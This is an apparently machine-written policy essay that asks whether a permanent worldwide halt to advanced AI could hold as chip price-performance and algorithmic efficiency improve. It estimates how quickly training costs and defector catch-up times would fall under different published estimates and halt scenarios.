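# Whether a permanent worldwide halt to advanced AI could last as computing gets cheaper

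## What a permanent halt would be and why it might not last

A permanent worldwide halt to advanced AI is a proposed policy under which every country would stop building AI systems above an agreed level of capability, with no date set for starting again. People who favour a halt fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they expect humans to lose control of it. Getting rival governments to agree to a halt would be difficult, and maintaining it would get harder over time as computer hardware gets cheaper and programming methods improve. A project that only the richest companies can afford today may come within reach of a small state in fifteen years, and of a private group some time after that. The ban could therefore hold at first but fail within a few decades, even if every government that signed it continued to comply.

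A halt here means any enforced stop to building more capable AI. Halts differ in how they are meant to end. A pause has a planned length. In March 2023, for example, an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training the largest systems for at least six months. A conditional halt lasts until somebody can show that the technology is safe. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists this as one way of slowing AI, and adds that it might become permanent for systems that turn out to be inherently unsafe. Relinquishment means giving up a technology with no planned date for resuming it. Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the word into the debate in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), where he used it for a decision to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting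 our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

A halt that is conditional on safety can be as hard to sustain as a permanent one. If nobody meets the safety condition for forty years, both kinds of halt have to last those forty years while chips get cheaper. A six-month pause largely avoids this problem because chips don't get much cheaper in that time.

### What goes into an AI system

Building an AI model takes compute, algorithms, data and skilled people. Compute means chips or the calculations they do. Algorithms are the methods by which a program learns, and data is the text, code, images and records it learns from. Researchers and engineers choose the methods and find out why a run has gone wrong. Compute is the easiest of the four for a government enforcing a halt to detect, because large amounts of it fill buildings and use a lot of electricity. Algorithms are harder to detect because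 a person can carry them across a border in their head.

Developers need compute both to train a model and to run it. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs are good. Running it means giving the finished model questions or tasks. MIT Technology Review (2017) reported that training a system takes far more computing than running it. It put the price of renting 800 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs) from Amazon for a week at about $120,000, or a little under a dollar per chip per hour. The gap between training and running has narrowed since then, because newer models use more compute to reason at length before they answer. The gap still matters for a halt, because anyone who steals or copies a trained model needs only enough compute to run it.

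The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does roughly 10^15 operations a second, and analysts often count other hardware in "H100-equivalents". A single H100 at full speed would take about 3,200 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. But chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of full speed, about 32,000 H100s would need three months to complete the same run.

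Better algorithms do the work of extra chips. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the FLOP, every existing chip becomes worth two for that purpose. Researchers express this as a product:

effective compute = physical compute × gain from better algorithms

The cost of training a model to a fixed capability falls as algorithms and hardware improve. If algorithms have become A times as efficient since some starting date, and a dollar buys P times as much computing, a training run that cost K dollars at the start now costs K / (A × P). As an illustration with round figures, if algorithms double in efficiency every year and computing per dollar doubles every two years, then after ten years A is 1,024 and P is 32, so a $10 billion run costs about $305,000. A halt that froze only algorithms would still let the cost fall to about $310 million, and one that froze only hardware would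 let it fall to about $10 million. The formula covers only computing costs, and salaries and data may not get cheaper at the same rate.

Such progress could also let unused hardware or methods accumulate during a ban, creating an overhang of capability that somebody could reach quickly once the ban ends.

### The instability argument

The argument that a halt would weaken over time has three premises and a conclusion, any of which could be wrong.

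1. The cost of reaching a given dangerous capability keeps falling during the halt. Evidence that the halt would itself choke off progress would defeat this premise. Chip companies that cannot sell to AI developers may invest less in better chips, and researchers may leave a field that the law has closed.

2. As the cost falls, more actors can afford a breakout, meaning an advance past the agreed limit. This premise fails if money is not what holds them back. A small group might have the funds and still lack the experienced engineers, or find nobody willing to sell it the chips. It also fails if dangerous capabilities need so much compute that decades of falling prices still leave them to the great powers.

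3. A larger number of actors, each with a smaller installation, is harder to watch. Inspectors might escape this problem by watching a few chokepoints instead of every user. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Slowing Moore's Law* that the semiconductor industry is so centralised, and its factories so expensive and exposed to state power, that global regulation of those factories could slow hardware progress. If that is right, it counts against the falling-cost premise as well.

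4. The chance that the halt fails in any given year therefore rises with time. Even if all the premises hold, this conclusion does not follow when fewer people want to break the ban as the years go by. Nor does it follow if the response window, the time others have to act before a breakout becomes decisive, stays long enough for them to stop whoever tries.

The instability argument claims that a halt becomes more likely to fail in any given year as computing gets cheaper. This is a stronger claim than saying that the total risk of failure grows over time, which is true of any ban that could fail at all. With a steady 1 per cent chance of failure each year, a halt has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, which is already a problem for a halt meant to be permanent, even without falling costs. If the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent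 and doubles every decade, the chance of lasting 50 years drops to about 4 per cent. A halt could last indefinitely with reasonable odds only if the yearly risk kept shrinking towards zero, as it might if the ban became a custom that nobody thought of breaking.

### Where the argument comes from

Joy wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and expected intelligent machines by about 2030. Joy thought computers would by then be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, based on a doubling every 18 months for 30 years. Joy worried that individuals or small groups could use the new technologies to cause destruction on a scale once possible only for states, because they would not need large facilities or rare materials. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time. Joy rejected defensive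 shields and escape into space, and concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic alternative.

Joy's model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. That decision rested on the insight that such weapons take enormous effort to create the first time but are easy to copy afterwards. Joy called verification a difficult problem, "but not an unsolvable one". It would be harder, in Joy's view, where forbidden work was harder to tell from legitimate work, and the technologies in question had commercial uses everywhere. Joy expected inspection on an unprecedented scale and strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

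The small scale and freely copied knowledge that make these technologies frightening to Joy also make giving them up hard to enforce. AI in 2026 fits this description only in part. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable that exist, still takes very large facilities full of specialised chips, so it looks more like the nuclear programmes that Joy thought comparatively easy to monitor. According to the instability argument, falling costs will make AI less like those programmes and more like the technologies Joy feared.

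The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied within months. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that these developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. This objection differs from the claim that a halt would be unstable, because it doesn't distinguish between stopping a development for thirty years, which may be possible, and stopping it for three hundred, which may not be.

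Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, supplied the best-known short version of the instability argument. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* records his remark that the lowest IQ with which a person could destroy the world falls by one point every year and a half. The remark is a joke modelled on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and nobody has measured this minimum IQ. Taken literally, though, it shows how a slow, steady fall in the requirement can produce a very fast rise in the number of possible defectors to watch. On the standard IQ scale, about one person in 31,000 scores above 160, and about one in 260 scores above 140. At Yudkowsky's rate, the threshold would fall from 160 to 140 in 30 years, and the number of people above it would grow about 120-fold.

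Yudkowsky (2022) later argued in *AGI Ruin* that humanity cannot simply decide against building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas), because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too, and that weaker actors with smaller shares of the world's computing power will follow. In his view, if all the powerful actors hold back together, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software comes to a severe halt worldwide. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how he arrived at two years or five actors, so these figures are best read as a guess about pace. The exception for a halt in hardware and software progress matters more, because it describes what a lasting halt would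 have to achieve.

Yudkowsky still called for a worldwide moratorium in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), with tracking of every GPU sold and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Someone who accepts the premises can thus use them to work out how strict a halt must be. It is unclear whether governments would keep such measures in place for decades.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the underlying idea most generally in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. A halt confined to AI would leave the rest of science running, so the conjecture implies that advanced AI would eventually arrive. The conjecture gives no date, so it is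 consistent with a halt that lasts two centuries before failing, and a halt that long would satisfy many people who want one.

Grace's main objection to such reasoning is that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as if it were unlimited, so that a delay that cannot last forever counts as no delay at all. Grace also doubts that economic pressure is as strong as the argument needs. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Cloning and genetically altering humans could make a country more competitive, but hardly any country pursues either. These examples concern the motives of possible defectors, which the cost figures don't measure.

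Uranium enrichment is weaker evidence that a halt could last. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the site If Anyone Builds It, cites nuclear fission as the classic case of successful control, since private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. This is good evidence that states can regulate a valuable technology. But enrichment still requires scarce material and conspicuous equipment, and the instability argument is about what happens when such requirements disappear.

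### The debate in late 2026

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. An American law could not by itself produce a worldwide halt, so some advocates have turned to treaties, including a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky cofounded.

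Some company leaders have asked for milder measures. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for companies to "pace the frontier", which he stressed does not mean halting the training of models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, moves to common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argued that an extra year or two spent making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend could greatly reduce the danger.

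Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's follow-up essay of 30 November, which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that building it safely is possible; Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. These reasons would carry weight even if chips never got cheaper, so they are separate from the instability argument, which would apply even if China and the United States both signed a treaty and kept it.

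Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the research group AI Futures Project, disagrees about both the goal and the time needed. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, perhaps one like the group's own Plan A. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The measures companies have offered so far would gain much less time. Lifland estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one, which Lifland expects would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

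## How fast the cost of a given AI capability falls

How fast the cost of training a model to a fixed capability falls depends on two yearly rates. Let h be the factor by which price-performance, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, grows each year. Let a be the factor by which better algorithms cut the compute needed each year. Then

cost after t years = starting cost / (h × a)^t

and the time the cost takes to fall by a factor F is ln F / ln(h × a). Because both gains compound, modest differences in the yearly rates become enormous. A factor of 1.4 a year multiplies to about 29 over a decade, and a factor of 3 to about 59,000. Most of the decline therefore comes from algorithms. Unfortunately, researchers can measure chip prices fairly well but algorithmic progress only roughly.

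### Chips

The newest measurement of h comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It used quarterly sales and estimated purchase prices for 24 AI chips, from early 2023 to the end of 2025, to calculate how much computing the average dollar bought. After inflation, the computing bought per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. So h is about 1.49, which means a doubling every 1.7 years.

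Price-performance grew unevenly, rising only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling annually as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. This record covers only three years, but longer records show similar growth. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016, or a factor of about 1.5 a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the same factor for the past six decades. Epoch AI's older *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of 2.07 years for machine-learning GPUs, which corresponds to h = 1.4.

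The newest figures are for peak performance at the prices large companies pay in a legal market, and a defector might pay far more. In 2024, for example, the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export limits, gave about a third as much computing per dollar as an H100. But the main effect of a high price is a short delay. Paying triple sets a project back by 2.8 years if only hardware improves, and by about nine months if algorithms also improve threefold a year.

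### Algorithms

Many discussions of a halt still take their value of a from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 using a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the amount of training text D:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

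The researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the data. Ho and colleagues assumed that each parameter and each word of text contributes more to a model's performance over time, so that the effective values of N and D grow exponentially. They estimated the two growth rates by fitting the equation to the models' scores. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

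One study found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would, at this rate, need only about 1,000 in 2024.

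Later work has made this estimate look less certain and, for recent models, probably too low. The method falsely assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given date. Anson Ho, the study's first author, conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that correcting for this might make the growth rate several times slower. A recalculation with updated data also widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

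The 2024 study also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now spend heavily on post-training, which turns the model into an assistant that can reason through problems. Newer studies capture some of the gains from post-training because they compare models on tests of skill. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. Its main method gives a sixfold gain a year, with uncertainty ranging from 2 to 50 across model families, and two alternative methods give 10 and 20.

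MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method and finds still faster gains. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that each set a new low for the training compute needed to reach that level. The median line gives a 16-fold gain a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. Each line is fitted to very few models, which can make the rate misleading. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models to a full year would give a 244-million-fold gain.

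Ho's personal best guess in February was tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Some other estimates are still close to the old figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4. In October, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. That figure is based largely on the compute needed to run a model, because Tadepalli wanted to know how much research AI systems could do on a fixed stock of chips.

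The lowest recent figure comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026 on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website. Researchers took a typical model design and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations, using at most 10^19 FLOP per run. Newer data and designs together improved training efficiency by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

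If data matters this much everywhere, a halt could be harder to sustain, because a defector can copy a dataset more easily than it can hire experienced engineers. But most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much such selections can improve, which would help a halt last.

### A $100 million run

Suppose that training a certain model costs $100 million when a halt begins. The cost has to fall 10,000-fold to reach $10,000, which many individuals could pay. If better hardware cuts the cost by a factor of 1.4 each year (h = 1.4) and algorithms don't improve, this takes about 27 years. If better algorithms also cut the cost by a factor of 3 each year (a = 3), it takes about 6.4 years.

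At current rates, hardware improvements alone would take 23 years to bring the cost of the run down to $10,000. Adding Ho's best guess of a = 10 shortens this to 3.4 years, and the ends of the 80 per cent interval give 8.4 and 2.1 years. Even the slow rate from the Dwarkesh experiment gives under eleven years. Depending on which estimate of a is right, a halt would have between about two and eleven years before the cost falls this far. None of these central estimates gives it several decades, but they all come from years without a ban, and a ban might lower a.

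### Catching up with a frozen frontier

A defector with few chips can also wait for better algorithms to make up the difference. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, estimated the wait in a 2026 essay. If the leading project stops while a defector with a share s of its compute carries on, the defector catches up once better algorithms have cut the compute requirement by a factor of 1/s. With 10 per cent of the leader's compute, it needs a tenfold cut, or 3.3 halvings, which would take a little over two years at 8 months each. With 1 per cent, it needs 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years.

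Ho and colleagues' original interval alone stretches the first figure from 1.4 to 3.9 years and the second from 2.8 to 7.8. Other estimates of a change the results further:

| Estimate of a | Yearly gain | $100 million run costs $10,000 (h = 1.49) | Defector with 10% of compute draws level | Defector with 1% draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh, small-scale experiment | 1.57 | 10.8 years | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
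| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5 | 7.0 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 | 6.4 years | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 4.2 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Ho, personal best guess, 2026 | 10 | 3.4 years | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, expected rate | 20 | 2.7 years | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |

Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause reduces research and the compute available for experiments, but adds that progress could speed up if AI systems do the research. Carlsmith considers the difficulty of restricting algorithmic research a serious and possibly insurmountable barrier to pauses lasting decades. Limits on compute could still hold for at least a few years.

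A defector could shorten the wait by replacing its chips at falling market prices, because it would then gain from h as well. At the 8-month rate, this reduces the two waiting times to 1.6 and 3.2 years. The defector could also train for longer. If the leader's last run took three months, a group with a tenth of the chips could repeat it in thirty months without better algorithms. If the group instead waited eleven months for better methods and then trained for just under a year, it would finish in about 23 months.

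The calculation also assumes that the defector starts with methods as good as the leader's, which may well be wrong. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Even within a single company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. If the defector's methods are a tenth as efficient as the leader's, closing that gap adds 2.2 years at the 8-month rate.

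*The Closing Window* (2026) raises the extreme case in which a single consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An H100, a far more powerful chip, completes about 10^22 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent of full speed. Leaving aside memory limits, algorithms would have to cut the compute needed for a 10^26 FLOP run about 8,000-fold before one H100 could finish it in a year. That would take 8.6 years if the requirement halves every 8 months, or 3.9 years if it falls tenfold each year.

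### Gains that grow with scale

A single value of a implies that a better method saves everybody the same proportion of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They changed one component at a time in a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes since the LSTM, an older network design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Both figures are far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

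Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they varied the scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one, because a transformer's error falls faster than an LSTM's as compute increases. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls in proportion to C^(−p) with the old method and C^(−q) with the new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p. The factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed then grows in proportion to C^(1 − p/q), where C is the compute the old method needs.

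The researchers extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed 352-fold and that all the algorithmic changes together cut it 3,360-fold. At 10^16 FLOP, the total reduction is only about 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware over a decade. They conclude that developers with large budgets have gained far more from algorithms than those with small budgets.

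This is less reassuring for a halt than it sounds, because nearly any defector worth watching would be large enough to use the gains of the past decade. One H100 at full speed can perform 10^16 FLOP in ten seconds. Four H100s at 40 per cent of full speed would complete 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in about three months.

Scale matters more for future gains. A defector starts with the methods that exist when the halt begins and has to improve on them, and Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the starting point. Their example is a series of increasingly large transformers that all use a refinement called mixture of experts. The series seems to gain about 63 per cent in efficiency every year when it is compared with LSTMs. But every model in it is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the yearly gain over ordinary transformers is zero.

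Part of the historical rate may thus have come from building bigger models with existing methods. If so, a defector trying to match the most advanced models from before the halt would not benefit from that part, because those models would no longer be getting bigger. The compute it needs would fall only when somebody found a better method or better data, so Carlsmith's waiting times would be too short.

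It is unclear how much too short the estimate is. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation spans several orders of magnitude, and the experiments didn't test improvements in data or post-training. Ho takes the scale argument seriously but doubts that it explains everything, because models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

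### Sudden jumps

Two changes account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. They are the transformer, introduced in 2017, and the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A smooth yearly rate is therefore a poor description of how the compute requirement fell.

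At the scale of compute used in 2017, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77. That equals more than four years of progress at the average rate, which halves the compute needed every 8 months. A defector with 1 per cent of the leader's compute would have closed most of the gap from this discovery alone. Governments that planned their inspections around the average could see little change for years and then lose four years of margin at once. A small group might not recognise such a method, though, because gains that grow with scale can look unimpressive in small tests.

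### Copying an old capability and reaching a new one

The fastest estimated falls in cost are for catching up to a level of capability that another developer has already reached. Advancing the frontier is much more expensive. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among major developers over the study period, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. But at the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance, and the training compute of the top model grew almost 5,000-fold.

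Copying a capability takes little compute partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation also works for reasoning. Once a frontier model can write out good chains of reasoning, smaller models can learn to imitate them, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* Estimates of *a* usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so they overstate the gain for anyone who doesn't have one to learn from. Distillation alone also doesn't produce a model better than the best existing one.

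How fast the cost falls therefore depends heavily on whether the dangerous capability already exists when the halt begins. If it does, the fast catch-up rates apply, and anyone who steals the model pays only to run it. Epoch AI found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance had fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline for frontier models at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to algorithms. Competition can't keep lowering prices for decades, because companies can cut their profit margins only so far. Even so, in a 2025 comparison by Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a consumer GPU trailed the frontier by a year or less.

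If the dangerous capability lies beyond the frontier, there is no model to copy, and somebody has to pay to develop the first one. Nobody knows what that would cost, but the formula shows how much the starting cost matters. At h = 1.49, a starting cost 100 times higher adds 11.5 years if only hardware improves, 3.1 years if algorithms also improve threefold a year, and 1.7 years if they improve tenfold. Beginning a halt well short of the danger therefore gains time, but at recent rates only a few years for each factor of 100 in starting cost. The first defector to reach the capability would also give others a model to copy.

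## Whether costs would keep falling during a halt

The measured rates of progress in chips and algorithms come from a period when companies spent more on AI every year. A halt would cut much of that spending, so costs might fall more slowly than those rates suggest.

### Algorithms when experiments stop growing

Researchers improve algorithms largely by trial and error. They train a model with a new method, compare it with one trained the old way, and try again. These experiments use a great deal of compute. The blogger felipecalerof estimates in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that the final training run uses only about 10 per cent of research and development compute.

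Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe this process with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the gain from better algorithms, the number that turns physical compute into effective compute. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is experimental compute, the computing used for experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is 0.5, doubling E raises the speed by about 41 per cent. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, each further 1 per cent improvement takes more experiments than the one before.

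Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of A can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which means that β times the growth rate of A equals λg. Exponential growth in experiments therefore produces exponential growth in efficiency, at the rate λg/β.

Now suppose a halt freezes E. The growth rate is then proportional to 1/A^β, so it falls as A rises. If A starts at 1 and r is its growth rate when the halt begins, the solution is

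A = (1 + βrt)^(1/β)

After a long time, A grows roughly as t^(1/β), so efficiency keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. If algorithms were improving 2.8-fold a year before the halt and β = 1, efficiency still doubles in the first year but rises by only 10 per cent in the tenth. The total gain over ten years is about 11-fold, or about 38-fold if β = 0.5, compared with about 30,000-fold at the old rate.

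Nobody has measured β precisely. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts λ/β at about 0.95. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With that ratio, β is probably not much above 1. The table below uses both values of β and the 0.95 ratio. It shows how long the cost of a $100 million training run would take to fall to $10,000 if chips offered 49 per cent more computing per dollar each year until something stopped the improvement.

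| What happens during the halt | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue as before | 6 years | 6 years |
| Research budgets stay fixed, chips get cheaper | 10 years | 11 years |
| Research compute stays fixed, chips get cheaper | 13 years | 16 years |
| Algorithms stop completely, chips get cheaper | 23 years | 23 years |
| Research compute stays fixed, chips stop getting cheaper | 190 years | 9,700 years |

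Freezing research compute delays progress by only about six to ten years if chips keep getting cheaper. The delay becomes very long only when the inputs that drive both cheaper chips and better algorithms are cut off. Fixing research budgets achieves less than fixing research compute, because the same money buys more experiments every year. Limiting the size of training runs may not restrain research at all. As felipecalerof points out, such a limit doesn't directly control the speed of algorithmic progress, so a government that wanted to control it would have to cap companies' research compute.

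Whitfill and colleagues used their equation to forecast how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. They measured progress by the time horizon, defined by the testing organisation METR as the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50 per cent reliability. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, it grows in proportion to compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's. OpenAI's projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI agents in the model reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and reach 80 per cent reliability on such tasks seven years later than the old trend suggests. A halt would slow the growth of compute much more than OpenAI projects.

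The evidence for the model is thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same but the amount of compute differs. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted over about four orders of magnitude. The researchers call this consistent with their theory but not decisive. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the time horizon has since begun to double about every four months. That fits the model only if the growth rate of compute also rose by about three-quarters.

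A bigger worry is the assumption that experiments limit progress and the number of researchers does not. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the equation and give them about two-thirds of the weight. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by 45 per cent instead of 50. Adding researchers makes a larger difference if experimental compute is frozen. If research staff kept growing by 60 per cent a year during the freeze, as OpenAI's has, then on the same figures algorithms would improve by about 35 per cent a year indefinitely. But AI companies would presumably shrink during a halt, and once the number of researchers stopped growing, algorithmic progress would again follow a power of time instead of an exponential.

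### Discoveries that need little compute

Many past discoveries needed so few experiments that a freeze would hardly have affected them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute behind 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Either a cap of eight H100s or a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them. A quarter needed almost no computation to check because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, although some of these needed many chips for a short time.

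The transformer was one of the two most valuable discoveries of the past decade and one of those that took the least compute. All the experiments in the paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 40 per cent of full speed could repeat them in 28 hours.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so the figures leave out failed attempts and much of the later work that showed the ideas held up in larger models. Excluding improvements that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop new ones was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s, and a cap would prevent more improvements. But researchers with few chips would probably plan their experiments more carefully and look for ideas that take little compute to test. Barnett concludes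 that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developers came close to the frontier despite hardware restrictions.

Economists can try to measure whether good researchers can make up for missing compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024. Staff became much more expensive relative to chips over that period. If the companies responded by shifting heavily towards chips, the two inputs can substitute for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, while if it is zero, extra researchers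 achieve nothing without more compute for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on how they counted experiments. Using raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that researchers can replace chips fairly easily. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to about zero. The data are too limited to show which is right, because there are only 27 observations and they had to assume that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year.

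If a halt stopped the largest models from growing, experiments close to their size would stop growing too, and would become cheaper each year as chips improved. Even if researchers need large experiments, they could afford more of them over time unless governments limited research compute directly.

### Chips without an AI boom

The table above suggests that chips matter more than algorithms to a halt that lasts decades. Chips are also needed for games, phones, cars and scientific computing, and the long-run record gives some reason to think that demand from these uses would be enough to keep costs falling. Computing per dollar has grown by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.5 a year for six decades, and for most of that time AI was a negligible part of the market. felipecalerof expects new manufacturing processes and better chip designs to keep arriving during a pause, and expects that stopping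 them would be very costly because it would mean preventing companies from building factories.

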